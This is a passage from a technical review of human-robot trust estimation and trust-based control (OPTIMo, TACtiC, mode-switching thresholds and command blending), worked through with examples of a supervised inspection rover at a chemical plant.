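Each operator has ten personal numbers: three for the trust update, four for takeovers and three for the buttons. Standard regression can't find them directly, because it would require the person's trust in every window as an input. Xu's software starts with random values for the ten numbers and works out the most plausible course of trust through the training sessions, using evidence from both before and after each window. It then adjusts the numbers so that this course makes the recorded behaviour as likely as possible, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Because the procedure can settle on a poor solution, the software runs it several times from different starting values.

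Xu set the window length and the amount of random variation by hand. When the procedure set the variation in the trust update instead, it tended to produce overconfident values and poor predictions.

The fitting is quick enough for practical use. In a later study, 46 people each spent about 20 minutes with the drone, and the fitting ran while they filled in a survey afterward. A new rover operator could supervise a short training round and start work with a personal model the same day. But that round would yield few direct reports of trust. Xu's participants gave one rating per session, so trust throughout training had to be estimated from five ratings and the button presses.

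### How accurate the estimates are

Xu fitted OPTIMo to each of the 21 researchers' first five sessions and used it to predict their ratings in the other five. Xu measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, and compared OPTIMo with three older methods.

Lee and Moray's time-series model, developed with their pasteurisation plant, calculates trust as a weighted sum of current and recent performance and faults. Xu's change model, a regression from the first drone experiment, predicts how much trust changes in a session. The simplest method, from Munjal Desai and Holly Yanco's work on search robots, adds up the button presses, counting +1 for trust gained and −1 for trust lost.

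| Model | Average error | Significant correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo, 3-second windows | 0.16 | 7 of 21 people |
| OPTIMo, 150-second windows | 0.12 | 7 of 21 |
| Time series, personal, robot's own data | 0.32 | 2 of 21 |
| Time series, personal, with outside performance data | 0.27 | 2 of 21 |
| Time series, one model for everybody, with outside data | 0.14 | – |
| Change model, personal, robot's own data | 0.76 | 2 of 21 |
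| Change model, personal, with the drone's true path | 0.36 | 3 of 21 |
| Change model, one model for everybody | 0.19 | – |
| Sum of button presses | – | 8 of 21 |

Among the personal models that used only data available during operation, OPTIMo had by far the lowest error. The time-series model for all operators did slightly better than the real-time version, but it needed an outside measure of whether the target was in view, which a working robot usually lacks. The change model did badly partly because it had to add up its predictions from session to session, so its errors accumulated.

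An error of 0.16 is nearly two-thirds of the distance between neighbouring labels on the rating slider. Whether that is good depends on how much a person's ratings vary. If an operator always rates their trust between 0.7 and 0.8, a model can achieve a low error by predicting 0.75 every time, but it will miss every loss of trust. The comparison did not include a constant baseline, such as repeating the last rating from training.

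The correlations show better whether a model follows a person's ups and downs, and OPTIMo's were significant for only 7 of the 21 participants. With five test ratings per person, only a very close match could reach significance, so the model may have worked for some of the other 14. However, Xu used a 10% significance level, at which chance alone would produce about two matches among 21 people. The sum of button presses matched the ratings of eight people, one more than OPTIMo. If the aim is to follow trust from session to session, a designer whose operators are willing to press buttons may therefore gain little from the full model.

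The table also suggests that fitting a separate model to each person can make estimates worse. With outside performance data, the personal time-series models had an error of 0.27, almost twice that of the single model for everybody. Personal models can overfit, which means they learn quirks of the training sessions that do not recur. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, found a similar problem when 51 people supervised a simulated swarm searching for survivors. They sorted participants into three groups by how their trust responded to good and bad performance. For two of the groups, a shared group model had smaller largest errors on a new session than personal models did. A rover could start a new operator on a group model and personalise it as the operator gives more ratings.

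OPTIMo's accuracy held up with a broader group in simulation, then dropped on a real vehicle:

| Study | People | Rating error | Takeovers predicted | Button presses predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | 46 | 0.14 | 73% | 58% |
| Real vehicle with the participant on board | 12 | 0.21 | 69% | 50% |

Random guessing among the three buttons would be right a third of the time. The takeover figures are harder to judge, because if takeovers were rare, a model that always predicted "no takeover" would be right in most windows.

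The 12 people in the vehicle had also taken part in the drone study, and Xu reused their models without refitting them. Xu suspects that sitting in a research vehicle worth over a million dollars made them more cautious, and many looked stressed during the practice drive. Their errors also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.18. If an operator trains on a simulator, the model may not fit how they behave when they could damage a real rover.

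### An independent test

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, compared OPTIMo with the time-series model and a new model of their own. They used data from 39 people who had controlled four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 threat alerts. The average error was 0.139 for OPTIMo, 0.101 for the time-series model and 0.072 for the new model. However, they removed the operator's behaviour from OPTIMo's inputs to give all three models the same data. The comparison therefore tests only the trust update and provides little evidence about the complete OPTIMo model.

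They criticize the update for being linear, which means a failure lowers trust by the same amount however much experience the operator has. Their own model estimates trust as α / (α + β), where α is a running total for successes and β is one for failures. In one illustration, they add 20 to α for each success and 50 to β for each failure. If the totals start at 100 and 50, trust is 0.67, and an immediate failure cuts it to 0.50. If 20 successes come first, trust rises to 0.91, and a failure then cuts it only to 0.83. An operator who has watched the rover complete a hundred rounds would probably also forgive a single drift more easily than a new operator would.

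Even this model did not fit everyone. Some participants' trust fluctuated widely, while four others reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did. The rover's recent performance would poorly predict the trust of an operator like these four.

### What OPTIMo can't tell apart

OPTIMo can distinguish distrust from a change of goal only if it receives separate input about the outside cause of the change. In Xu's experiments, the task specified when participants had to switch to a new boundary, so the software had that information. The rover has no such information when its operator spots a dripping valve.

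Suppose the participant with the published values trusts the rover at 0.95 and drives it off the track for a minute to look at the valve. With the track out of the camera's view, the steering software finds no edge and p drops to 0. The trust update lowers the estimate by 0.0118 in the first window and 0.0089 in each of the next 19, to about 0.77. The filter does not correct this drop, because the constant joystick use is consistent with a loss of trust. Reporting an outside cause would not fully solve the problem, because e appears only in the takeover formula. The designer would also have to pause the performance input during a detour.

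A habit of micromanaging can also look like distrust. The personal constant in the takeover formula is meant to account for this habit, but a high constant and low trust both make takeovers more likely. The participant with a constant of 131.2 has a 91.5% chance of taking over at a steady trust of 0.82. Someone with a constant of about 147 and otherwise identical values has the same chance at a trust of 0.92. Only ratings and button presses can distinguish a high constant from low trust. In Xu's studies, several people kept intervening although the robot was following its target very well. If a rover operator starts micromanaging after training, for instance because watching the screen is dull, the model's trust estimate will wrongly fall.

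OPTIMo also doesn't account for the reason for a failure. In Xu's first experiment, one staged failure happened at a junction where the task required the drone to follow a different road. Participants knew that the drone could not change its target, and on average their trust rose slightly during that flight. Their trust fell when the drone lost the road for no apparent reason. The trust update would subtract the same amount in both cases. A rover operator who knows that the software can't handle a gate may likewise trust it no less after it stops at one.

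The performance value p can be wrong because it records only whether the software finds an edge. If that edge is the rim of a puddle, p stays at 1 and the update raises the trust estimate while the operator's trust is falling.

A better measure of performance would help with the puddle. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) describes software that learned to score a robot arm's movements after a person demonstrated the task by moving the arm. The software used these scores to update a model similar to Guo and Yang's, 20 times per task. In five test runs, the model's estimates were between 0.2 and 9.3 percentage points from the person's ratings, but there was only one participant. The scores also relied on the arm's distance to obstacles. The rover would need to know its distance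 to the ditch, and a camera that can misread puddles would measure that poorly.

### How a wrong estimate shows in use

When the estimate is too low, the rover gives up control or slows down for no reason the operator can see. After the trip to the valve, it might crawl along a dry track that it had followed perfectly an hour before. If this annoys the operator, their actual trust may fall.

An estimate that is too high is harder to notice, because the rover may keep steering while a distrustful operator watches every turn with the joystick ready. OPTIMo detects nothing unusual until the operator takes over.

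A single number can also hide conflicting evidence. Suppose the rover has lost the track several times, but an inattentive operator keeps pressing "trust gained". The filter may then put half of the probability near 0.3 and half near 0.9. The average is 0.6, a level to which the filter assigns little probability. Xu nevertheless recommends tracking the average, because the most probable value can jump from one peak to the other. A rover could use the average to track changes in trust but ask the operator for a rating before acting on an estimate with two peaks.

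The designer can also compare predicted takeovers with actual ones. Xu suggests this for detecting people who intervene unnecessarily, but it can reveal an outdated model too. If the model predicts takeovers in 5% of windows but, for ten minutes, the operator takes over in 40% of them, either the personal values no longer fit or the operator has a reason the model doesn't include. The comparison can't show which, so the rover should ask the operator before it changes its behaviour.

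Ratings help correct the estimate, but *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) distinguishes reported trust from the intention to delegate. A rover operator may rate their trust at 0.8 and still not intend to let the rover steer past the next puddle.

### Estimating risk and workload as well

OPTIMo attributes takeovers to trust, habit and reported outside causes. An operator whose trust in the robot hasn't changed may also take over because the situation looks dangerous. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) therefore estimates trust, perceived risk and workload together, and identifies which of the three influence each person's reliance.

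Twenty people rode in a driving simulator with automation they could switch on and off. The road was sometimes quiet and sometimes passed through a construction zone, where the car had to move into the opposite lane. At certain stops, the participants rated all three states. The model recorded once a second whether the automation was on and whether the car was in a construction zone.

The estimator keeps a range of possible values for each state, whereas OPTIMo keeps probabilities. It assumes that a rating can be wrong by only a limited amount. Suppose a driver rates their trust at 0.60 on a scale with steps of 0.05, and the rating may be off by up to 0.10. Rounding can add another 0.025, so trust must lie between 0.475 and 0.725. The range widens over time because unknown influences may change the driver's trust, and it narrows when a new rating or the driver's use of the automation rules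 out some values. The designer needs to estimate only the limits of the errors, which takes less data than estimating their probabilities.

Jeevanandam and Jain used the ranges to predict whether drivers would rely on the automation up to 60 seconds later. The predictions were better than those of a particle filter, a common probabilistic method, and the advantage was clearer over longer periods. The test did not include OPTIMo. The automation also never made a mistake, so the experiment did not test how well the estimator follows trust after a failure, the case OPTIMo was built for.

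The separate states still matter for interpreting a takeover. In a related driving model, *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025), perceived risk typically changed fastest and trust slowest. So if a rover's operator grabs the joystick as a forklift approaches and lets go once it has passed, a brief rise in perceived risk is a more likely explanation than a sudden loss of trust. OPTIMo would count the takeover as evidence of lost trust unless something reported the forklift as an outside cause.

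A range can also be too wide to act on. If the rover is set to hand over the steering when trust is below 0.6, a range from 0.475 to 0.725 doesn't determine whether it should. The rover then needs a default, such as keeping the current mode until the next rating.

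## Switching modes when trust crosses a threshold

A rover with an estimate of its operator's trust needs a rule for acting on that estimate. The simplest rules use a trust threshold, a value at which the rover changes its behaviour, for example "hand over the steering when trust falls below 0.6". The designer has to decide what to compare with the threshold, whether to use one threshold or two, whether to use the same values for every operator, and what the rover does when trust crosses a threshold.

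The rule can use the level of trust or its recent change. Suppose a sceptical operator's trust has been steady at 0.5, while a confident operator's has dropped from 0.95 to 0.85 in the last ten seconds. A threshold of 0.6 on the level takes the steering away from the sceptical operator's rover but not the confident operator's. A threshold of −0.05 on the change does the opposite. The level suits decisions about how much of the job the rover should do, while the change suits detecting that something has just gone wrong. Change is also easier to estimate. If an estimator always puts trust 0.15 too high, every level is wrong, but the error cancels when the rover subtracts one estimate from another.

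With a single threshold at 0.6, a trust estimate that fluctuates between 0.59 and 0.61 would switch the rover back and forth between modes every few seconds. Using two thresholds, one for leaving a mode and one for returning to it, reduces this switching.

A single threshold for all operators needs no training data from each one, but it won't suit everyone. Williams and colleagues classed 59.2% of the people who supervised their simulated swarm as ambivalent, 32.6% as pessimistic and 8.2% as optimistic, based on how their trust responded to performance. A threshold that suits the majority would probably switch modes too often for the pessimists and too seldom for the optimists. *Tele-Traversability* likewise warns against a fixed, uniform threshold for operators' judgements of risk, because the indirect view and delayed feedback of remote driving amplify the differences between people.

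The right threshold may also depend on what could go wrong. Webb and Hunt want rescue teams to write down in advance when a robot's autonomy will change, with measurable thresholds if the robot makes the change. In their examples, an unreliable drone near civilians would drop to lower autonomy, while a trusted, slow rover mapping an empty building could have full autonomy. At the chemical plant, the rover might need a trust of 0.8 to steer past the gate where staff walk, but only 0.5 on the empty track behind the tanks.

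When trust crosses the threshold, the robot can hand over control completely or only restrict its own actions. A full handover is risky if the operator is on the phone, because there may be nobody steering for a few seconds.

### How TACtiC detects a loss of trust

Xu's Trust-Aware Conservative Control (TACtiC) acts on trust estimates from OPTIMo. It uses the recent change in trust, two thresholds and values specific to each operator. When trust drops, TACtiC makes the robot steer more slowly and smoothly, and the operator decides whether to take over by teleoperation.

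The signal that TACtiC compares with the thresholds is the trust shift. TACtiC remembers OPTIMo's previous five estimates, which cover 15 seconds:

- If trust has just risen, the shift is the latest estimate minus the lowest of the previous five.
- If trust has just fallen, the shift is the latest estimate minus the highest of the previous five.
- If trust has not changed, the shift keeps its last value.

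Xu based this on two findings from psychology. People judge an experience mainly by its most extreme moment and its most recent one, and they recall recent events more easily than old ones. Old evidence can also be irrelevant, since a drone that followed a coastline well may struggle with a road. The 15 seconds match the average time between takeovers in Xu's earlier drone experiment.

Suppose the rover's operator has a loss threshold of −0.03 and a gain threshold of +0.02. The rover enters its conservative state when the shift falls below −0.03 and leaves it when the shift rises above +0.02:

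| Time | Estimated trust | Compared with | Trust shift | Conservative state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.80 | – | – | Off |
| 3 s | 0.81 | Lowest, 0.80 | +0.01 | Off |
| 6 s | 0.82 | Lowest, 0.80 | +0.02 | Off |
| 9 s | 0.80 | Highest, 0.82 | −0.02 | Off |
| 12 s | 0.78 | Highest, 0.82 | −0.04 | On |
| 15 s | 0.79 | Lowest, 0.78 | +0.01 | On |
| 18 s | 0.805 | Lowest, 0.78 | +0.025 | Off |

The rover slows down when trust falls to 0.78 and returns to normal speed when trust recovers to 0.805. Neither step from 0.82 down to 0.78 would have been enough alone to slow it, but the shift, unlike a simple rate of change, adds the two steps together. Trust doesn't have to climb back to 0.82 before the rover speeds up, because the rule measures recovery from the lowest recent point.

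The short memory makes the rule insensitive to slow changes. If trust falls steadily by 0.005 per three-second update, the shift never goes beyond −0.025, so the rover doesn't react even though trust drops by 0.5 in five minutes. Similarly, if trust recovers by only 0.003 per update after a fall, the shift stays at +0.015 and the rover remains in its conservative state however high trust gets. A designer could fix both problems by adding a threshold on the trust level itself.

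The rule also takes time to react. With one participant's published OPTIMo values and only performance as input, the shift passes −0.03 at the fourth update, 12 seconds into a failure. A rover moving at one metre per second has travelled 12 metres by then. An operator who takes over will usually lower the estimate sooner, but TACtiC can't replace an emergency brake.

### Setting the thresholds from past takeovers

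TACtiC sets its thresholds using the same training sessions that OPTIMo uses to learn about the operator. For each takeover, the software finds the most negative trust shift while the person was steering. The loss threshold is the median of these values. For the gain threshold, the software finds the largest positive shift between the end of each takeover and the person's next press of "trust gained", and again uses the median.

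Suppose the rover's operator took over five times in training, and the largest falls in trust were 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08. The median fall gives a loss threshold of −0.03. If the largest gains afterwards were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the median gain gives a gain threshold of +0.02.

The loss threshold is a median, so by design it does not catch every takeover. In this example, only the falls of 0.05 and 0.08 would have put the rover into its conservative state. The advantage is that one extreme episode, such as a near miss at the ditch, barely affects the threshold.

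The method assumes that people take over whenever the robot misbehaves, and that they press "trust gained" once it has learned from the correction. It works without the reason for each takeover. Xu expects takeovers for other reasons, such as a change of target, to have little influence, because such events did not significantly reduce trust in the first drone experiment. But many of them would move the median toward zero. If the two smallest falls in the example came from detours to look at a dripping valve, the threshold without them would have been −0.05. Including them would make the rover slow down for smaller losses of trust than the operator's real objections justify. If an operator never presses "trust gained", the software has no data for the gain threshold.

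The thresholds also stay fixed after training. Xu suggests letting them change as operators get used to the robot's abilities and limitations. Experience with real aircraft is consistent with this. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) discusses how both trust and trust thresholds vary over time as the factors behind them change.

### Driving more slowly and smoothly

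Xu wanted the conservative state to help when the robot consistently does the wrong thing, such as following the wrong edge, and when it moves erratically because its camera image is noisy. To define conservative driving, Xu studied reports on aggressive driving and found that the factors in fatal crashes involved either breaking limits, such as by speeding, or making unexpected movements. TACtiC therefore reduces the speed and smooths the steering.

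The smoothing mixes each new steering command with the previous smoothed one:

smoothed(k) = a · smoothed(k − 1) + (1 − a) · command(k), where a = e^(−Δ/τ)

Here Δ is the time between commands and τ is a time constant, with larger values giving more smoothing. Xu tested a mild and a strong version on a robot that processed ten camera frames a second. If the rover's software suddenly asked for a 20-degree turn, the two versions would respond as follows:

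| Version | Speed | τ | Weight of a new command | Turn after half a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 100% | – | 100% | 20 degrees |
| Mild | 80% | 0.5 s | 18% | 12.6 degrees |
| Strong | 60% | 1.0 s | 10% | 7.9 degrees |

This suits a rover whose software alternates between following the track and following the glare from a puddle. If the commands alternate between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right, the mild version of the filter reduces the swing to about 1 degree each way. But the filter can't distinguish glare from a real bend, so the rover also turns late when the track bends.

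When the software steadily follows the rim of a puddle toward the ditch, smoothing only delays the mistake. Slowing down gives the operator a little more time to react. A rover 4 metres from the ditch reaches it in 4 seconds at 1 metre per second, 5 seconds under the mild version and 6.7 seconds under the strong one. Xu also intended the slowdown as a signal to the supervisor, who may step in to help if the robot seems hesitant.

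TACtiC alters only the robot's own commands, so the operator's steering still reaches the wheels unfiltered. It requires no information about what went wrong or how the steering software operates, because it only changes the software's output. Xu could therefore add it to the existing drone and vehicle software without building a separate detector for each kind of failure.

### Forty-six people and a simulated drone

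Xu tested TACtiC with 46 people and also used their results to check OPTIMo's accuracy. They came from the computer science school at McGill University, and 32 were graduate students in robotics. After practising and training a personal OPTIMo model, each person supervised three versions of the drone, in varying order, along a highway, a forest path and a coastline. One version used mild TACtiC, one used strong TACtiC, and the baseline had neither TACtiC nor a trust estimate. All three could learn from the supervisor's corrections, an ability Xu had already found to improve teamwork.

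Participants knew that some of the drones would react to their trust, but they saw only the labels A, B and C and got no signal when a drone entered its conservative state. They spent about 20 minutes in total with the three drones. Xu used two objective measures of teamwork, how much of the boundary the team covered and how often the person took over. The subjective measures were trust and how hard the drone seemed to be trying to collaborate.

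The mild version ranked first on both the objective and the subjective measures. The objective rankings of the three drones differed only weakly (p = 0.061), meaning that differences at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the drones were equally good. The subjective rankings differed much more clearly (p = 0.003), and a follow-up test confirmed the preference for the mild version. None of the four measures showed a significant difference on its own.

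Xu suggests that the single measures were similar because they covered whole sessions, while the conservative state was active only rarely and briefly. The baseline robot was also already good. The evidence that people liked the mild version is considerably stronger than the evidence that it improved the work.

Xu designed the strong version to respond to lost trust, but it was the least trusted of the three, below even a drone that did not respond to trust. Most participants still found it more collaborative than the baseline. Many acknowledged that it was trying to help but were frustrated by its extreme slowness and delayed reactions. A rover that drops to 60% of its speed whenever its operator looks doubtful could lose trust in the same way.

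The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from responding to trust. Several participants praised the drones for following the curvy coastline smoothly without turning into every small inlet, which is an effect of the steering filter. A drone that always used the filter, or slowed down at random moments, might have impressed them as much. To find out, a researcher would have to compare TACtiC with a version that makes the same changes for the same total time but at moments unrelated to trust.

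In one participant's recorded sessions, most takeovers and button presses came from teaching the drone to follow each new boundary, and only a few were reactions to poor tracking. TACtiC may therefore have been responding partly to changes of task. Slowing down could still be useful then, because a robot should be careful while it learns a new target.

### Twelve people in a research vehicle

Xu field-tested TACtiC on the SL-Commander, an electric research vehicle, at a Canadian Space Agency site. Twelve of the 46 people took part. Each rode in the passenger seat around a one-kilometre gravel course with narrow passages, junctions, parked cars and a watery ditch. After a practice lap, they completed one lap with mild TACtiC and one with the baseline, in random order; Xu did not include the strong version.

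The passengers controlled the speed, which started at zero and could rise to 20 km/h. Only four of the twelve felt comfortable enough to reach the maximum. Because people in preliminary tests had slowed down when their trust fell, Xu's software also treated each reduction in speed as a report of lost trust. A passenger's caution can therefore reduce the speed twice. If a passenger slows from 20 to 19 km/h to pass a parked car, and the software takes this as a loss of trust and turns on the conservative state, the vehicle slows further to 80% of 19, or 15.2 km/h.

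On average, people finished the course faster with TACtiC than with the baseline, trusted the vehicle more and found it more collaborative. They took over about as often with both. None of these measures differed significantly. TACtiC also came first in the overall objective and subjective rankings, but not significantly (p = 0.564 and p = 0.248). If nobody's results tied, these p-values correspond to 7 of 12 people doing better with TACtiC and 8 of 12 preferring it. If the two systems were equally good, results at least this favorable to TACtiC would occur by chance 39% and 19% of the time, respectively.

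Xu attributes the similar number of takeovers to the many obstacles and the passengers' caution. He attributes the lack of significance to the small number of people and laps. The two versions also behaved identically for most of each lap, because salient losses of trust were rare. Xu still regards the trial as further support for TACtiC, since the averages mostly differed in the same direction as in the simulation. A more cautious reading is that the trial showed the system working on a real vehicle but was too small to show whether it helps.

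TACtiC also addresses only distrust. If an operator trusts the rover so much that they stop watching the screen, the trust shift does not make the rover slow down. Xu proposes extending the approach to overtrust, which would need a different response because slowing down might reassure an operator who should be more alert.

### Switching between manual and autonomous modes

In the other common design, control switches completely between the human and the robot. In *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems* (Saeidi and Wang, 2015), computed trust and self-confidence determine whether a robot drives autonomously or under manual control. Saeidi and Wang calculate both from objective measures of how the human and robot are working together. "Trust" here is therefore a score for how much the robot deserves to be trusted, which may differ from the operator's attitude.

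The operators in Lee's pasteurisation plant tended to choose automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and a simple rule can copy that choice. Suppose software scores the rover's recent driving as T and the operator's as S, both from 0 to 1. The rover drives if T − S is above 0.1, the operator drives if it is below −0.1, and the mode stays the same in between. With invented scores, a rainy round might go like this:

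| Situation | T | S | T − S | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry track | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.2 | The rover |
| Puddles appear | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | The operator |
| The video link begins to lag | 0.5 | 0.45 | +0.05 | The operator |
| The lag gets worse | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 | The rover |

In the last row, the rover regains steering control even though it is driving no better than when it lost that control. The rule only compares the two drivers, so it also needs a minimum score below which the rover stops.

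T and S are also hard to keep current because only one side drives at a time. While the operator steers, the rover produces no driving to score, so T could stay at 0.5 long after the track has dried. One solution is to keep the steering software running in the background and compare its commands with the operator's. Xu recommends this, along with showing the software's commands on screen during takeovers so that supervisors can see when the robot is ready to continue. S is the harder of the two because a supervisor who is only watching does no steering for the software to score.

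The two scores may also influence each other. Williams, Yuh and Jain model them together in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, to help autonomous systems correct too much or too little reliance. If a rover's failures make the operator feel like a better driver by comparison, T − S could fall further than the failures alone would justify. This effect matters more for a system that estimates what the operator feels than for one that scores driving.

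Saeidi and Wang report experiments showing that their scheme can capture how people allocate control. The scheme is useful for predicting what an operator will do, but it also reproduces people's mistakes, so the researchers added an algorithm that gradually moves the operator toward a better pattern. It uses nonlinear model predictive control, which forecasts the results of several possible actions, carries out the first step of the best plan and then forecasts again. If an operator lets the rover drive for 30% of the round when 70% would be better, the algorithm might first set a target of 40% and raise it as the operator adapts. Saeidi and Wang demonstrated this correction only in simulation.

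They also derived tools for predicting how the scheme affects the robot's performance and the operator's workload in the long run. A designer needs these predictions to know whether a threshold will leave the rover in one mode most of the time. Saeidi and Wang (2019), in *Incorporating Trust and Self-Confidence Analysis in the Guidance and Control*, again used the two signals, this time for semi-autonomous and autonomous mobile robots. In tests with human operators, trust-based decision aids from the same university, Clemson, generally improved the robot's performance and reduced workload compared with letting the operator allocate control, and participants tended to prefer the aids.

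A robot can also start the switch based on confidence in its own work. Roehr and Shi proposed this for a team of exploration robots in *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes*, as part of what they call a trust-based relationship between operator and system. The robot then doesn't have to estimate how much the operator trusts it. But its confidence can be misplaced, and an operator's loss of trust might reveal that something is wrong.

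False alarms are more disruptive under full switching than under TACtiC. If the rover wrongly detects a loss of trust under TACtiC and drives at 0.8 instead of 1 metre per second for 30 seconds, it falls six metres behind schedule. If it wrongly switches to manual under full switching, the operator has to put down the phone and steer. A designer who uses full switching should therefore require stronger evidence of lost trust before the rover switches, for example by lowering the threshold or asking the operator to confirm.

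### When high trust leads to manual control

So far, low trust has meant less autonomy. In *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018), by contrast, the robots plan their own routes when trust is low, and the operator may plan them by hand when trust is high.

This makes sense because the automatic planner is the safe option. It divides the area into cells and moves the robot from the centre of one cell to the centre of the next, which lets the designers guarantee that the robot's movement matches the plan. A human can place waypoints anywhere, including in a narrow gap between two obstacles, but nobody has verified the resulting route. The operator therefore needs to trust the robot to get through the gap. If they do and are not overloaded, the system switches to manual planning.

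The manual route can be shorter. Suppose the cells are ten metres wide and the rover has to reach a point three cells east and four cells north. If it can't move diagonally between cells, it travels 70 metres, while a straight line is 50 metres.

*Trust-based Human-Robot Collaboration (HRC) for High-Level Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (Wang, 2020) adds a monitor that compares the robot's actual path with the safety requirements. If the monitor detects a violation, the automatic planner takes over regardless of the level of trust. The trust estimate combines elements of Lee and Moray's model with OPTIMo and allows for correlations between trust in neighbouring robots, since watching one robot fail may reduce trust in the one next to it. Wang tested the methods in simulation.

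Here the human takes over the planning, but the robot still has to follow the route the human draws. The chemical plant's rover might use trust rules in both directions at once. Low trust in its edge detection would give the operator more of the steering, while high trust in its ability to follow waypoints would let the operator draw a shortcut between two tanks. The designer has to ask which mode is safer and which ability the operator is trusting before choosing the direction of a trust rule.

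### Trust thresholds outside the laboratory

Field robots that switch control according to an estimate of trust were still rare in 2025 and 2026. In 2021, *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* called for computational trust models that could inform mode switching. Much of the recent work is still about these models, with switching left to future work.

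Williams and colleagues plan to use their trust estimates to adjust an autonomous system's behaviour, but their 2025 study only estimates trust. Wang, Hou and colleagues studied how trust develops during flight tests on a real aircraft. Their work could help a designer choose thresholds, but it doesn't test an automatic rule for switching modes.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) comes close to providing a rule for switching modes. In this experiment, people were more likely to let a delivery robot work autonomously when a model estimated that their trust was high, and the estimates agreed with the trust they reported. The paper leaves a policy that acts on trust in real time to future work. It also found that a long explanation was the most effective way to repair low trust, while denial was the most effective way to prevent a loss of trust after a failure. This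 is a problem for any threshold on trust, because a rover that denied having drifted toward the ditch could keep its operator's trust above 0.6, and so keep control of the steering, without driving any better.

*Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (2023) provides more direct evidence that updating the trust estimate helps. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, robots inferred trust during the mission and adjusted their autonomy levels to match. Teams succeeded more often and had a lower workload than with robots whose levels stayed fixed. The fixed levels were also based on trust, which participants had reported in an earlier stage. The comparison supports adjusting autonomy during the mission, but it doesn't compare trust with other signals.

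Switching modes based on task performance has come closer to practical use. In *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robot*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) found that operators' workload and performance on demanding secondary tasks improved when the system could also switch modes, compared with when only the operator could. They also tested such a system on a physical robot.

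A designer could apply a trust threshold without a trust estimator by counting failures. In construction-style tasks, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) observed a threshold of two failures for people's willingness to delegate to the robot again. The researchers suggest that a robot could automatically escalate to a human after two consecutive errors, and they plan to test such policies on building sites. The rover could likewise ask for help after two consecutive drifts, but it would need a reliable way to detect them, which its camera alone doesn't provide.

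## Blending human and robot commands by a trust-dependent weight

A rover that switches modes at a trust threshold changes drivers all at once. Under blending, a change in trust shifts the balance between the operator and the software gradually, because the authority weight α in the weighted sum now depends on the estimated trust T:

u_final = (1 − α(T)) · u_human + α(T) · u_robot

The simplest rule sets α equal to T, so an estimated trust of 0.7 gives the software 70% of the steering. A designer may keep α between limits such as 0.1 and 0.9, so that neither side loses all influence.

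*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching as a special case of blending, in which one side always has the full weight. One reason it gives for allowing intermediate weights is that people usually prefer to keep as much control as possible, so a complete switch to the robot may leave them less satisfied.

Papers differ on whether α stands for the human's share of control or the robot's. In *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), α multiplies the operator's command, so a higher value means more human control.

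### Two good commands with a bad average

Suppose a barrel stands on the rover's track, with a ditch to the left. The rover has to steer between 12 and 25 degrees left to pass between them. The video link is lagging, so the operator oversteers to 30 degrees, while the software commands 14. At a trust of 0.75, the blended command is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 14 = 18 degrees, and the rover gets through.

Averaging works here because both commands follow the same route and differ only in how sharply they turn. Averaging also works for the tracking task in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), where participants moved a small handle to guide the tip of a robot arm along a ten-second path. The robot's command was always the correct position on the path, so if a participant's command was 4 cm off, an equal blend would put the tip 2 cm off.

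Weighting commands by trust can produce a bad blend even when the software is right. Suppose a rover's operator steers 30 degrees left, the software steers 14 degrees left, and the operator's trust is 0.25. The rover then steers 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 14 = 26 degrees left and ends up in a ditch, because the operator's distrust gives the software too little weight to correct the mistake.

Now suppose there is no ditch, and the rover can pass the barrel on either side by steering at least 12 degrees. The operator steers 20 degrees left and the software 20 degrees right:

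| α | Blended steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 degrees right | Passes |
| 0.7 | 8 degrees right | Hits the barrel |
| 0.5 | Straight ahead | Hits the barrel |
| 0.3 | 8 degrees left | Hits the barrel |
| 0.1 | 16 degrees left | Passes |

Either command alone would avoid the barrel, but any weight between 0.2 and 0.8 causes a collision. If trust falls slowly from 0.9 to 0.1 on the approach, the steering passes through every angle that hits the barrel, whereas switching from one command to the other would skip those angles. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) introduces the same formula with a warning that its simplicity is deceptive.

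Designers sometimes fix the weight in the middle of this range. The *VFH+* controller averages the operator's joypad commands with those of an obstacle-avoidance module, using a constant weight of 0.5 that was chosen heuristically. This is reasonable as long as the module and the operator tend to pass obstacles on the same side. The operator can also turn blending on and off with a button, or in a mixed-initiative system the robot can do so, so blending only has to run where it helps.

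One remedy is to average probabilities instead of steering angles. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols* adds randomness to the human's and the robot's commands, which ensures that their blend is always well defined. Suppose the operator would go left 90% of the time and right 10%, and the software would do the reverse. An equal blend goes left half the time and right half the time, and never straight ahead. The rover has to keep the direction it draws, because if it drew a new one ten times a second, the turns would cancel out and it would still hit the barrel.

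### A joystick that pushes back

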